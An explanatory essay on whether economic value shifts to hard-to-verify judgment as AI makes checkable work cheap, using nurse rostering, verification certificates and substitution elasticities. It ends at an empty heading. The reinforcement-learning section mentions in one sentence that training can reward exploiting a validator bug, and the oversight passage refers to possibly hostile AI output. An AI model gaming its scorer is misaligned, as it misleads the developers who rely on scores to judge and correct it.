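# Whether economic value concentrates in the hard-to-verify parts of work

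## What counts as checkable work, and what counts as value

Checkable work is work that takes far less effort to verify than to do. A large jigsaw puzzle, for example, can take an evening to assemble, but anyone can see at a glance that it is complete. Hard-to-verify work has no check that is both easy and reliable. People may dispute the standard or be unable to put it into words, the outcome may take years to arrive, or checking may take as much effort as the work itself. Most expert jobs contain both kinds. As artificial intelligence (AI) makes checkable work cheap, economists, AI researchers and company founders disagree about where the economic value of expert work will end up.

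*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) presents a model in which economic value moves to the hard-to-verify part of work. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what human minds do.) In the model, the cost of one more unit of measurable work falls to zero, including creative and analytical work wherever a metric can capture it. The human capacity to validate results and take responsibility for them stays scarce. Wu (2026), in *Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not*, summarized the argument at a July town hall hosted by a California state senator: "If it can be measured, it can be industrialized." Programmers report something similar. Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy on becoming "a bottleneck" in knowing what to build and why. Osmani (2026), in *Earning taste and judgment*, urges junior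 programmers to develop taste deliberately, because AI agents now do the repetitive work that used to teach it. Taste here means the ability to tell, before the outcome is known, which ideas or designs will prove good.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) took the other side when they announced Mechanize, a startup that builds simulated workplaces for training AI. They expect the "lion's share" of AI's value to come from automating ordinary labor, and they measure the market by total wages, which are about $18 trillion a year in the United States and over three times that worldwide. *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, an essay on the site of the research organization Epoch AI, argues that a researcher's job takes initiative and long-range coherence as well as reasoning, so by the time AI can do all of it, AI can also do most other jobs, which are worth far more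 in total.

The same camp expects the hard-to-check remainder to shrink. Foody (2025), in *The Economy will Become an RL Environment Machine*, predicts that people will do each task once, to teach it to a model. (RL is reinforcement learning, training by scored attempts.) Foody runs Mercor, which supplies experts for this teaching, and describes a project in which 100 people looked for mistakes by an AI agent. At first all of them found some, but six months later only 20 could. After Mercor added tools and tasks that would take a person over ten hours, all 100 were useful again. So the remainder shrank for one set of tasks and grew back when the tasks got longer. Mechanize and Mercor both sell training material, which is a reason to want better evidence than their forecasts.

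Part of the disagreement is about what the terms mean. Checkable work is a different category from ordinary labor. A ward nurse does ordinary labor that requires a lot of judgment, while a proof in pure mathematics is elite work that a computer can check line by line. "Value" is also ambiguous, because the total wages paid for a kind of work don't show whether that work is a bottleneck.

### A job in five steps

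Almost any job has five steps. Someone chooses the problem, specifies what would count as solving it, does the work, checks the result and decides whether to use it. Software that assigns a hospital's nurses to shifts is a useful example because researchers have worked on it since the 1970s.

Problem choice means deciding which question or project deserves effort. A hospital that is losing nurses might raise pay, hire more people or fix its rosters. *Developing nurse and midwife centred rostering principles using co-design* (Holton, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 688 nurses and midwives at three Australian health services. Of those who answered the question, 59% had taken leave in the previous six months because of roster-related fatigue. That is a reason to work on rosters, but no calculation settles whether it is stronger than the case for better pay.

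A specification defines a correct result precisely enough to check work against it. For a nursing roster, it would include how many nurses each shift needs, how much rest must follow a night shift, and how heavily a refused request should count. Hospitals often lack such a specification or keep it hidden. In a survey by Holton and colleagues, only 31% of nurses and midwives said their ward had roster guidelines.

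Execution means producing a result once the problem and the standard are set. In shift scheduling, that means filling in the grid of names and shifts. Checking compares the grid with the specification, and a manager then decides whether to post it. Gerlach, Renggli and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring nurse perspectives on AI-based shift scheduling*, ran four focus groups with Swiss nurses and managers, none of whom had used an AI scheduling system. The participants wanted people to keep making that final decision, and one said that "a computer can't feel how someone's really doing."

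Suppose one round of this work takes 100 hours, with 80 spent on checkable execution and 20 on judgment. These figures are invented for illustration. Judgment means deciding what is wanted and whether a result serves it when no written rule settles the question. It covers the choice of problem, much of the specification and the final decision. The example leaves out checking against written rules because a computer can do it in very little time.

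### What a program can confirm about a roster

*Second International Nurse Rostering Competition (INRC-II)* (Ceschia, Dang and colleagues, 2015) gives a specification of this kind for a contest between rostering programs. Four hard rules allow no exceptions: a nurse works at most one shift a day, every shift has its minimum staff, nobody fills a role without the skill for it, and nobody works a forbidden sequence, such as an early shift the morning after a late one. The other rules are soft, and breaking one adds penalty points. Each shift assigned to a nurse who asked not to work it adds 10 points, and each nurse missing from a shift's ideal staffing adds 30. The goal is a roster that breaks no hard rule and has the lowest total penalty.

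Finding the best nurse roster is hard, but checking that a finished one obeys the rules is easy. *Bi-Objective Receding-Horizon Scheduling of Nurses and Hospital Service Robots* (2026) describes nurse rostering with staffing requirements and forbidden sequences as strongly NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The contest's validator, a program that runs quickly, counts violations and adds up penalties. The roster in the organizers' sample output breaks no hard rule and scores 1,695 penalty points, 70 of which come from seven shifts assigned against nurses' preferences.

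A score of 1,695 is not enough to tell whether a better roster exists. That takes a lower bound, a number that no roster's penalty can fall below, which is usually found by solving an easier problem. Hu, He and colleagues (2023), in *A branch-and-price approach for the nurse rostering problem with multiple units*, define the task as picking one complete schedule for each nurse, then relax it so that the program may pick half of one schedule and half of another. No hospital could use the result, but every real roster is also a permitted answer to the relaxed problem, so the relaxed minimum, L, can never exceed the penalty of the best real roster. A roster with penalty P is therefore at most (P − L)/L worse than the best possible.

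A toy case shows what a proof of such a bound looks like. Ana, Ben and Chloe have all asked for Saturday off. The ward needs someone on duty who can run the dialysis machine (Ana or Ben), someone with chemotherapy training (Ben or Chloe) and someone who may supervise trainees (Ana or Chloe), and one nurse can meet two of these needs. Let a, b and c equal 1 for a nurse who works and 0 for one who stays home. Then:

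- a + b ≥ 1
- b + c ≥ 1
- a + c ≥ 1

Adding the three lines gives 2(a + b + c) ≥ 3, so a + b + c is at least 1.5. The number of nurses must be whole, so at least two must work. A roster that calls in exactly two is therefore optimal, and anyone can confirm this by adding and rounding up, without knowing how the program found the roster.

Those few lines are a certificate, which is evidence attached to a result so that a quick procedure can confirm that the result meets its specification. *Verifying Integer Programming Results* (2016) introduced a file format for such certificates and a simple program to check them. *Safe and Verified Gomory Mixed Integer Cuts in a Rational MIP Framework* (2023) explains that optimization software is too large and intricate for a formal proof that its code is correct, but each answer it gives can carry a certificate built from three elementary moves: adding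 constraints together, rounding, and splitting into cases. However, *Helly systems and certificates in optimization* (2021) points out that a certificate of optimality can be very long compared with the problem, even when checking it is quick for its length.

Bounds vary widely in how much they show about a solution's quality. *Improved upper bounds for five IHTC-2024 benchmark instances via exact reoptimization* (Gippini Requeijo, 2026) improves five record solutions to a wider hospital problem that covers surgery and patients' rooms as well as nurses. The official validator found no broken hard rule in any of them. Published lower bounds put one solution within 0.81% of the best possible, which can fairly be called near-optimal. For another the gap was 30.31%, which may reflect a poor solution or merely a weak bound. Gippini Requeijo also kept the patients' side of all 60 published solutions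 unchanged and let a solver reassign only the nurses. The solver proved an optimal nurse assignment for nine of them, all small, within three minutes each.

Checking work exactly against rules doesn't show that the rules are fair. In the nurse-rostering contest, one missing nurse adds the same penalty as three unwanted shifts. Somebody chose that ratio, and the validator would apply it exactly even if it were a bad one.

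Writing fairness into the rules moves the difficulty to choosing a definition of fairness. *Temporal Fairness in Decision Making Problems* (2024) uses a formula that a computer can evaluate at once, dividing the worst-off nurse's satisfaction score by the best-off nurse's. A roster on which two nurses score 6 and 8 gets 0.75, while one on which both score 3 gets a perfect 1, although each nurse is worse off. *A General Framework for Physician Rostering Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2025) presents software that can encode "very different implementations of fairness", so someone still has to pick one.

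Nurses do not settle on one standard of fairness either. In *Fairness and Decision-making in Collaborative Shift Scheduling Systems*, Uhde, Schlicker and colleagues (2020) interviewed three nurses in a retirement home and then tested the themes on a larger sample. The nurses wanted equal treatment when asked in general terms, but when given a concrete conflict they judged by need and said a doctor's appointment should take priority over a hairdresser's. One of them complained about a colleague whose contract allowed only morning shifts, but on reflection called the arrangement fair.

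### From certificates to disagreement

Checks differ in how much a pass establishes. From strongest to weakest, five kinds look like this for the roster:

| Kind of check | Roster example | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked certificate | A proof that no roster can have a penalty more than 1% lower | Whether the rules are the right ones |
| Executable test | Running the software on 50 past months and validating each roster | Months unlike those 50 |
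| Expert with a scoring guide | A nurse manager grades the roster on ten written criteria | The grader's errors and whatever the guide omits |
| Slow real-world outcome | Resignations over the next two years | Whether the roster caused them |
| Question on which experts disagree | Whether parents should have first claim on school holidays | The answer itself |

The validator belongs in both of the top two rows. It checks a finished roster against every written rule, so a pass is as good as a proof that the roster obeys them. When a hospital wants to know whether the software will always produce such rosters, the validator can only check a sample of the software's output.

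Much testing of AI on professional work falls in the middle row. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* describes one such test, APEX-Agents, which gives an AI system a realistic set of files and a task that professionals wrote, then grades the output with a rubric, or scoring guide. Mercor (2025) recommends rubrics even where experts support several valid opinions. In those cases, a rubric can make the grades consistent, but only by adopting some of the opinions and dropping others.

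Tasks at the bottom of the table are hard to check for a different kind of reason. *Benchmarking real work* separates tasks whose goal is unclear from tasks whose goal is clear but whose success is hard to confirm. For example, a hospital can count its resignations if it waits, but waiting will not settle who deserves Christmas off. The cost of a check also does not simply track its strength. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, argues that checking is cheap where human judgment is the standard and expensive where the answer depends on facts about the world. On that account, a language model might soon grade rosters against a manager's criteria for pennies, while next year's resignations would still take just as long to observe.

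### What AI can learn from, and what anyone can prove

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring its attempts and reinforcing those that score well. For rosters, the system would propose thousands of grids, the validator would score each one, and training would adjust the system's internal numbers to make low-penalty grids more likely. Nobody has to supply a good roster to copy. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), says that training language models on automatically checkable puzzles in mathematics and code led them to strategies that look like reasoning. According to Epoch AI, AI companies have since widened the range of tasks, and Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on training environments. The method rewards whatever raises the score, including exploiting a bug in the validator.

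Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, turned the link between checking and training into what Wei calls verifier's law: the more verifiable a task is, the more easily developers can train AI to do it. Wei breaks "verifiable" into five conditions:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. Many checks can run at once.
4. The check tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
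5. The check ranks solutions by degree, so that a slightly better one scores slightly higher.

The roster validator is fast, runs in parallel and ranks rosters by how good they are. Whether it meets the first and fourth conditions depends on the disputed penalty weights.

Karpathy, in *Verifiability*, sets only three conditions for a task to be verifiable. The environment must be resettable, so that a new attempt can start; efficient, so that the system can make many attempts; and rewardable, so that an automated process can score each one. For tasks that fail these conditions, AI has to rely on imitation or on skills that carry over from other training. Karpathy writes that older software automated what programmers could "specify", whereas AI automates what people can "verify". By "specify" he means spelling out the procedure step by step. In the five steps, a specification describes the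 wanted result and leaves the procedure open, so AI needs one as much as the validator does.

Wei supports the law by observing that AI has solved most benchmarks and that most benchmarks are easy to verify. But Wei also notes that a hard-to-verify benchmark would struggle to become popular. This weakens the inference, because the record contains few hard-to-verify tasks to compare with the verifiable ones. *Benchmarking real work* similarly argues that existing evaluations undersample work that is hard to evaluate.

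Both lists describe what AI can train on, which is more than anyone can prove, because training can use a scorer that is often but not always right. The check also doesn't have to be available when people use the system. Kim gives the example of competition mathematics in *Rethinking Verifiability*. During training, a program compares each answer with an answer key. A new problem has no key, and confirming a bare answer can be almost as hard as finding it. A model can therefore become very good at problems whose individual answers nobody can easily confirm. A rostering system could likewise learn from managers' past grades and produce rosters that managers like, without proof that any particular roster is good.

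Proof-based oversight is the stricter standard, because people accept an AI system's output only if it comes with a certificate that a trusted verifier accepts. The system can be opaque or even hostile, because acceptance depends on the verifier. A sound verifier rarely accepts a wrong result, so a roster checker that skips the rest rule is unsound. A complete verifier accepts correct results that are properly proved, so a checker that rejects legal night shifts because it mishandles midnight is incomplete. Completeness does not guarantee that anybody will find a proof, even with self-proving models, which learn to supply proofs with their answers. Gippini Requeijo's solver reached no proof in 51 of 60 cases, though some of those nurse assignments may be optimal. Soundness and completeness are also relative to the specification, so even a perfectly sound verifier will accept an unfair roster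 if the rules permit it.

### Four meanings of value

Judgment takes up 20% of the hours in the roster job, but its share of the spending depends on pay. Suppose execution costs $40 an hour and judgment $80. The hospital then spends $3,200 on execution and $1,600 on judgment, so judgment's share is a third. That share would rise if execution became cheaper, even if the judgment stayed the same.

Marginal value is what one more unit of an input adds to output. An 81st hour of drafting might improve the roster very little. Gippini Requeijo's gains on solutions that other teams had already polished were between 0.075% and 0.125%. A 21st hour of judgment, perhaps spent asking the night staff what they would change, might add a lot, or nothing if the manager asked them last month. Marginal value depends on how much of each input the hospital already has, and neither the timesheet nor the payroll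 shows that.

Value can also mean what would be lost if a step were removed entirely. Without execution there is no roster, and without a specification nobody can say whether any roster staffs the ward. Each loss is close to total, so the losses add up to far more than 100% and cannot serve as shares. People who call judgment indispensable often have this sense of value in mind. They are right, but filling in the grid is equally indispensable.

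The $18 trillion that Barnett and colleagues cite is total spending on US wages. It includes pay for judgment, so it does not show how much is spent on checkable work. Catalini and colleagues call human verification the binding constraint on growth, which is a claim about marginal value. They mean that once execution is abundant, more of it adds little until someone can vouch for the results. Both claims could be true of the same hospital. A software company might earn most of its revenue by replacing the 80 hours, while the other 20 still delayed the rosters.

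The two sides do disagree about how long those 20 hours will stay hard to check. Barnett and colleagues intend their simulated workplaces to include long tasks that lack clear criteria for success. If systems can learn such tasks well enough for hospitals to rely on them, the constraint Catalini and colleagues describe loosens too.

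## Why cheap execution can shift value to judgment

Suppose software cuts the price of drafting a nursing roster by 99%, while the hospital pays the same hourly rate for the manager who decides what the roster should achieve. The manager's time might then account for nearly all of the hospital's spending on rosters or almost none of it, depending on how easily extra drafting can replace the manager's judgment. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, s. If drafting becomes 1% cheaper relative to judgment, the hospital uses about s% more drafting per hour of judgment.

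Suppose the roster job again takes 80 hours of execution and 20 of judgment, but every hour costs $50 to keep the arithmetic simple. The job costs $5,000, and execution makes up 80% of that. For now, "value" means a share of this total cost.

Let the price of execution fall to a fraction p of its old level. The amount of execution per hour of judgment then grows by a factor of p^(−s). Spending is price times quantity, so spending on execution for each dollar of judgment changes by a factor of p × p^(−s), which is p^(1−s). That ratio started at 0.8 to 0.2, and so:

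judgment's share of spending = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × p^(1−s))

With execution at a hundredth of its old price (p = 0.01), and judgment still at $50 an hour, the results look like this:

| s | Judgment's share of spending | Judgment per roster | Cost of a roster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 20 hours | $1,040 |
| 0.5 | 71% | 5.6 hours | $392 |
| 1 | 20% | 30 minutes | $126 |
| 1.5 | 2.4% | 2 minutes | $74 |

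With s = 0, the hospital can't substitute drafting for judgment. Every roster needs 80 hours' worth of drafting and 20 hours of judgment, so the cost of drafting falls to $40 while the cost of judgment stays at $1,000. With s = 0.5, the hospital can replace some judgment with drafting, and it gets an equally good roster from 224 hours' worth of drafting and only 5.6 hours of judgment. For instance, the software might produce fifty complete rosters and the manager might pick one instead of working out every trade-off in advance. With s = 1.5, the manager spends two minutes on each roster and nearly all the money goes to software, even though software is a hundred times cheaper than before.

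Economists call two inputs complements when s is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. When s is exactly 1, the extra drafting the hospital buys offsets the lower price, so the shares stay the same however cheap drafting gets.

Judgment's share also depends on how far the price of execution falls. With s = 0.5, halving that price raises judgment's share only from 20% to 26%, while a tenfold cut raises it to 44%. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) makes the related argument that bottlenecks can let workers benefit from automation, but only if it vastly outperforms them.

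The formula does not mention checking. The expensive 20% could be the manager's judgment or a porter carrying printed rosters to the wards, and the arithmetic would be the same. The conclusion that value moves to hard-to-verify work follows only if AI makes checkable work cheap and leaves the price of other work unchanged. Wei's verifier's law is a reason to expect that for a while. The formula also omits checking as a separate scarce input, which is central to the model of Catalini and colleagues.

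### A larger share of a smaller bill

At s = 0.5, judgment's share of spending rises from 20% to 71%, but the whole roster now costs only $392, so the amount spent on judgment falls from $1,000 to $280, or from 20% to about 5.6% of a roster's original cost. Total pay for judgment would hold steady only if the hospital ordered 3.6 times as many rosters, and a ward needs one roster a month however cheap rosters are.

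Other products have more room to grow. Let e be the elasticity of demand, meaning that a 1% fall in price raises sales by about e%. Let c be the new cost of the product as a fraction of the old cost (0.078 in this example), and suppose the price falls in line with cost. The condition for judgment's total pay to rise then takes three steps:

1. Judgment per unit of product shrinks by a factor of c^s. Here that is the square root of 0.078, or 0.28, which turns 20 hours into 5.6.
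2. The number of units sold grows by a factor of c^(−e).
3. Total spending on judgment therefore changes by a factor of c^(s−e). Because c is less than 1, this is an increase exactly when e is greater than s.

With s = 0.5 and e = 1, customers buy almost 13 times as much, and total pay for judgment rises to 3.6 times its original level. If e is 0.3 instead, they buy about twice as much, and total pay for judgment falls by 40%.

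In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas uses a threshold of 1 for the similar question of whether a firm hires or fires after its workers become more productive. In Imas's example, ten workers each make one calculator a day. If each learns to make ten and customers still want about ten in total, the firm fires nine people. Labor is the only input in this example, so labor per calculator falls as fast as cost. When s is below 1, judgment per unit falls more slowly than cost, so a smaller increase in demand is enough to offset the fall in judgment per unit.

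The same uncertainty about demand applies to professional jobs. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggested that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, accepts that this can happen. Lawyers who no longer review routine documents could spend the day on strategy, and a cheaper and better service could bring in more clients. But there could also be less work for lawyers, and fewer lawyers.

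So far, judgment has cost $50 an hour. If few people have the judgment a job needs and new people take years to acquire it, extra demand raises their pay instead of their number. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks*, model workers who choose tasks according to wages and find that productivity is especially sensitive to tasks with few people to do them. But the rise in pay depends on extra demand. If e is below s, hospitals and law firms want less judgment at the old rate of pay, and having few people who can supply it only makes the fall smaller.

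### When one bad step spoils the rest

Another argument for judgment concerns its marginal value rather than its share of spending. The economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model calculates a product's quality by multiplying the quality of all its steps. The model is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986.

Suppose each of the roster job's five steps is done 90% as well as it could be, and the roster's quality is the product of the five. The roster is then 0.9^5, or 59%, as good as it could be. Improving the specification adds only 0.9^4, or 66%, of what it would add if the other four steps were perfect. If software makes the drafting and the checking flawless, only two of the other steps are imperfect, and the same improvement adds 0.9^2, or 81%. The marginal value of a better specification rises by nearly a quarter, although the manager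 is no better at writing specifications.

*Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes the economist David Autor, who draws from Kremer's model the general conclusion that making some steps cheaper or more reliable "increases the value of the remaining human links". This applies to any step that people still do, including dull ones.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add the worker's time to the model. A worker divides a fixed number of hours among the steps, and a machine can take over a step at a given quality. The worker then spends the freed hours on the remaining steps, which Gans and Goldfarb call the focus mechanism.

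In the model as Imas sets it out, the quality of each step is proportional to the time spent on it, and output is the product of the steps' quality scores. Suppose each hour adds one point. A worker with ten hours for five steps spends two on each, and output is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32. A machine then takes over drafting and checking and scores two points on each. The worker spends the ten hours on the other three steps, which now score 3.33 points each, and output rises to 2 × 2 × 3.33 × 3.33 × 3.33, or about 148. Any machine score above 0.93 on each of its two steps would raise output, even though that is less than half the two points the worker scored there.

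The more than fourfold increase in output from automating two of the five steps is suspiciously large, because it assumes that a third hour on a step adds as much as the first. If two hours were already enough for each remaining step, output would stay at 32, and the hospital would need six hours of work instead of ten. Automation would then make the worker less busy but not more valuable. How much extra time helps surely differs between tasks such as negotiating with a nurses' union and choosing a font.

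Multiplying qualities is also different from having a low elasticity of substitution. In a product, doubling one factor offsets halving another, which is how inputs behave when s is exactly 1. The spending formula then leaves judgment's share unchanged, so the O-ring model can raise the marginal value of judgment without raising its share of spending. Kremer's version, however, caps quality, since a step can't be better than flawless. Once drafting is flawless, more of it adds nothing, and spending on it falls along with its price, as it does at s = 0.

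The focus mechanism also lasts only while workers have other tasks to focus on. Imas imagines that automating one task costs $10 million. If the job has 19 other tasks, the firm still has to employ someone to do them. If the task is the last one left, automating it saves the firm a whole salary, so the incentive to automate is strongest for the last task. A reader's comment under the essay warns white-collar workers that they will become more and more valuable and then suddenly stop being valuable.

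Gans and Goldfarb give another reason to expect jumps. They find that firms may adopt automation in bundles even when machines improve smoothly, because automating one task changes the return to automating others. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) reaches a similar result by modeling the order of tasks, where much of the gain arrives only when AI is good enough to handle several consecutive steps. A formula with one constant s describes such a change badly, because judgment's share at the hospital might stay the same for years and then change sharply within months.

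Firms can also redraw jobs, which affects who gets the benefit. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) shows that a firm may keep its top job intact while eliminating the less expert role that used to perform the automated task. In a hospital, the head nurse might keep the judgment work and the salary while the clerk who drafted the rosters loses their job.

### Baumol's quartet and Jones's weak links

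In the 1960s the economist William Baumol pointed out that performing a string quartet takes as many musicians and as much time as it did when the piece was new. Musicians' pay has risen anyway, because otherwise people would leave for better-paid work. Concerts have therefore become more expensive relative to manufactured goods, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease. "Value" in this argument means price, which can rise even if the musicians' work stays the same.

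Judgment could become more expensive for the same reason. If AI makes other industries so productive that a ward manager could earn $100 an hour in one of them, the hospital has to pay $100 too. At s = 0.5, that raises judgment's share of spending from 71% to 78%, even though an hour of the manager's time achieves no more than before.

Stanford economist Charles Jones applies related reasoning to whole economies. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) observes that people have about 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s, but are nowhere near 100 million times more productive. Computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but people "must still decide what matrix to invert". Jones calls such tasks weak links, and said in a talk based on the paper that they are where scarcity comes from and therefore earn high returns.

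Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build this into a model in which s between tasks is below 1. Even an infinite amount of some tasks then leaves total output finite. Autor (2026), in *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the formula for the gain. If tasks that make up a fraction k of costs become free and unlimited, and the amounts of everything else stay the same, output grows by a factor of

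(1 / (1 − k))^(s / (1 − s))

Software is about 2% of the US economy, so if the elasticity of substitution between software and everything else is 0.5, unlimited free software would make the country about 2% richer. In the roster job, execution is 80% of the work. At the same elasticity, unlimited free execution would let the same 20 hours of judgment produce five times as much. At an elasticity of 0.3, where execution substitutes less easily for judgment, those hours would produce only twice as much.

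The assumed value of s also strongly affects forecasts for the whole economy. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports a calculation by Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labor (half of all inputs) and GDP rises by 19%. The formula gives that figure when s is about 0.2, but GDP would double if s were 0.5.

In the March 2026 draft by Jones and Tonetti, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the broad historical pattern of automation. If the whole economy instead behaves like the computer industry, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor thinks even Jones and Tonetti's fast scenarios are too slow. Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner than they do, and therefore expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared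 with 13% in their fastest case.

That disagreement is about how quickly the weak links are automated. The speed matters just as much for judgment, because the spending formula assumed that people would keep doing those 20 hours of work. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which accumulating data lets machines take over more tasks. In that model, the spread of automation outweighs the Baumol effect, even when tasks are complements, and a growing share of income goes to the owners of capital.

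In the roster example, with s still at 0.5 and p at 0.01, human judgment's share of spending drops from 71% to 53% if AI takes over half of the judgment at the same low price as the drafting. The share returns to its original 20% only when AI has taken over about 88% of the judgment. The hard-to-check remainder could therefore shrink a great deal, as Foody and the founders of Mechanize expect, and still take a larger share of spending than it did before AI. But by the time the share is back to 20%, a roster costs $74, and only $15 of that pays for human judgment.

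History suggests that the boundary moves. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87% of the growth since then in total factor productivity (output relative to all the labor and capital used) would not have happened. They used ChatGPT's research tool to date the automation of tasks, and they themselves call this measurement "heroic".

The long-run outcome depends on whether there will always be tasks that only people can do. If there are, Autor notes, labor's share of income in Jones and Tonetti's model tends toward 100%. Autor contrasts this with an economy in which computers can do every task. In that economy, an hour of human work is worth only the computing power needed to replace it. This value stays constant while the economy grows exponentially, so people still have plenty of work to do, but the economy would lose little if they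 stopped.

*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) examines the approach to full automation. In its benchmark case, labor income depends on the size of the human-only part of work multiplied by the productivity of everything around it. Labor income collapses if the human-only part shrinks faster than that productivity grows. Fortune (2026) reports a related prediction by the economist Pascual Restrepo that when AI advances in sudden leaps, workers whose tasks it can't yet do earn large but temporary wage premiums.

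### Spotting opportunities and knowing what pays

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, divide judgment into two skills. Opportunity judgment is the ability to notice that something could be better, which is close to choosing which problem to work on. Payoff judgment is knowing which action to take in a given situation. They ask whether a tool that makes execution easier is worth more to people who have more of each skill, so "value" here means the benefit a person gets from the tool.

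They find that it always is for opportunity judgment. In their simplest model, a worker spots a possible improvement with probability γ, carries it out for a net benefit of M, and then looks for another, stopping the first time they fail to spot one. The expected total benefit is γM / (1 − γ). Someone who spots the next improvement half the time expects M, while someone who spots it 90% of the time expects 9M. If a tool doubles M by making each improvement easier to carry out, the first person gains M and the second gains 9M.

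The result assumes that the tool does not change γ. An AI system that also suggests what to improve might raise γ to 90% for both people. The first would go from M to 18M and the second from 9M to 18M, so the person with less opportunity judgment would gain more. Whether AI can do this well is a separate question, but "always" applies only to tools that leave people to notice what to improve.

A tool can make payoff judgment more or less valuable. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses AI to diagnose patients. A better diagnosis is worth little to a doctor who doesn't know what treatment should follow, so the tool and payoff judgment are complements. But people also put in less effort when they have a tool. If their effort falls so much that the work succeeds less often than before, payoff judgment becomes less valuable because there are fewer successes to apply it to.

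Invented figures show how this can reverse the result. Suppose a successful improvement to a roster is worth $100 to a manager who always knows how to use it, and $50 on average to one who knows how to use it half the time. Without the tool, each manager succeeds 90% of the time at a cost of $30 in effort. With the tool, each puts in only $5 of effort and succeeds 80% of the time. The better judge's net benefit rises from $60 to $75, and the worse judge's from $15 to $35, so the tool is worth $15 to the better judge and $20 to the worse one.

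In the particular equations Agrawal and colleagues use to study wages, the two effects cancel, and payoff judgment doesn't affect the tool's value. In those equations, a better tool first narrows pay gaps and later widens them, if people differ enough in execution skill to begin with. At first the tool mostly helps people who are bad at execution, since someone with half the skill gets twice the boost. Later, differences in opportunity judgment matter more. So judgment could still become more valuable later even if an early study finds that AI shrinks the gap between strong and weak workers.

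The same economists were also cautious in an older paper, *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018). They consider a bank deciding whether to block a card payment. The bank needs to predict whether the payment is fraudulent, and to know how costly it would be to refuse an honest customer or let a thief through. They call working out those costs judgment. They find that better prediction and judgment are complements as long as judgment is not too difficult. They also assume that only people can exercise judgment, so their model can't predict how long that will remain true.

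### The missing estimate

Nobody appears to have estimated s between execution and judgment directly. According to Agrawal and colleagues, little empirical work even separates the skills involved. They mention one exception, an experiment in which Roldán-Monés randomly gave an AI tool to participants in a university debating competition. Weaker debaters became clearer, while stronger ones improved in credibility, rhetoric and refutation. If clarity is execution and the rest is judgment, the tool replaced execution and amplified judgment. This is only an interpretation, because the experiment didn't measure either skill separately.

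The available estimates of s are for other pairs of inputs. Jones and Tonetti assume an s of 0.3 between tasks, based on studies of substitution between labor and capital, such as machines and buildings. One review of those studies argues for an average of 0.3, and recent papers find values between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these as upper limits because firms also respond to prices by moving tasks from people to machines, which makes labor and capital look more interchangeable than the tasks are. If 0.3 also held between execution and judgment, a hundredfold fall in the price of execution would raise judgment's share of spending from 20% to 86%.

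Their second piece of evidence is that computers' share of income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% in recent years, while computing power grew enormously. When s is below 1, an input's share should fall as it gets cheaper. But this drop is small. If computing became 100 times cheaper over that period and nothing else affected its share, the formula gives an s of about 0.92. A tenfold fall in price would give 0.84, and a thousandfold fall would give 0.95. With an s of 0.92, judgment's share would rise from 20% to only 27%.

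The gap between 0.3 and 0.92 probably reflects the new uses people found for computers as they became cheaper. An s of 0.3 describes an economy in which the division of tasks between people and machines stays fixed, and a forecast of where money will go over the next twenty years can't assume that. Computers and everything else are a poor proxy for drafting and judgment, but even this rough calculation is a reason to doubt forecasts in which nearly all the money goes to judgment.

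The elasticity may also vary by buyer. Lashkari, Li and colleagues (2026) derive an elasticity of substitution between labor and AI for computer vision in *AI and Scale*. Training or adapting a model is a fixed cost, so AI's advantage over people depends on how much of a task there is to do. A company that sells rostering software to a thousand hospitals could afford to train a system on managers' decisions, while a single hospital might find it cheaper to keep asking the manager.

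Writers sometimes report assumed elasticities as findings. In its January Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) analyzed how people use its AI, Claude. According to The Scaffold's *The Work That Remains*, the data implied that AI would add 1.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth if tasks were separable, but only 0.7 to 0.9 points with an elasticity of 0.5. The Scaffold, a newsletter from a company that sells job assessments, calls this an empirical confirmation of the O-ring framework. But the 0.5 was an assumption, so the lower figure estimates how complementarity would affect growth and isn't evidence that tasks are complements.

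*Don't write off human labor yet* argues that the elasticity between capital and labor will probably determine who is right about human work, and cites tentative evidence from labor data that demand for human "specification" is growing. Such growth would fit a low s, but also a higher s combined with fast-growing demand for the products.

Telling these apart requires records of how people spend their time. Gans calls for data on the hours spent on each task before and after a firm adopts AI, and measures of how well people do the tasks that remain. If drafting became 100 times cheaper and managers went from 20 hours of judgment per roster to 5.6, with no loss of quality, s would be 0.5. Establishing that the rosters were still as good would be harder than counting the hours, because it also requires judgment.

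## What happens when checking is the scarce input

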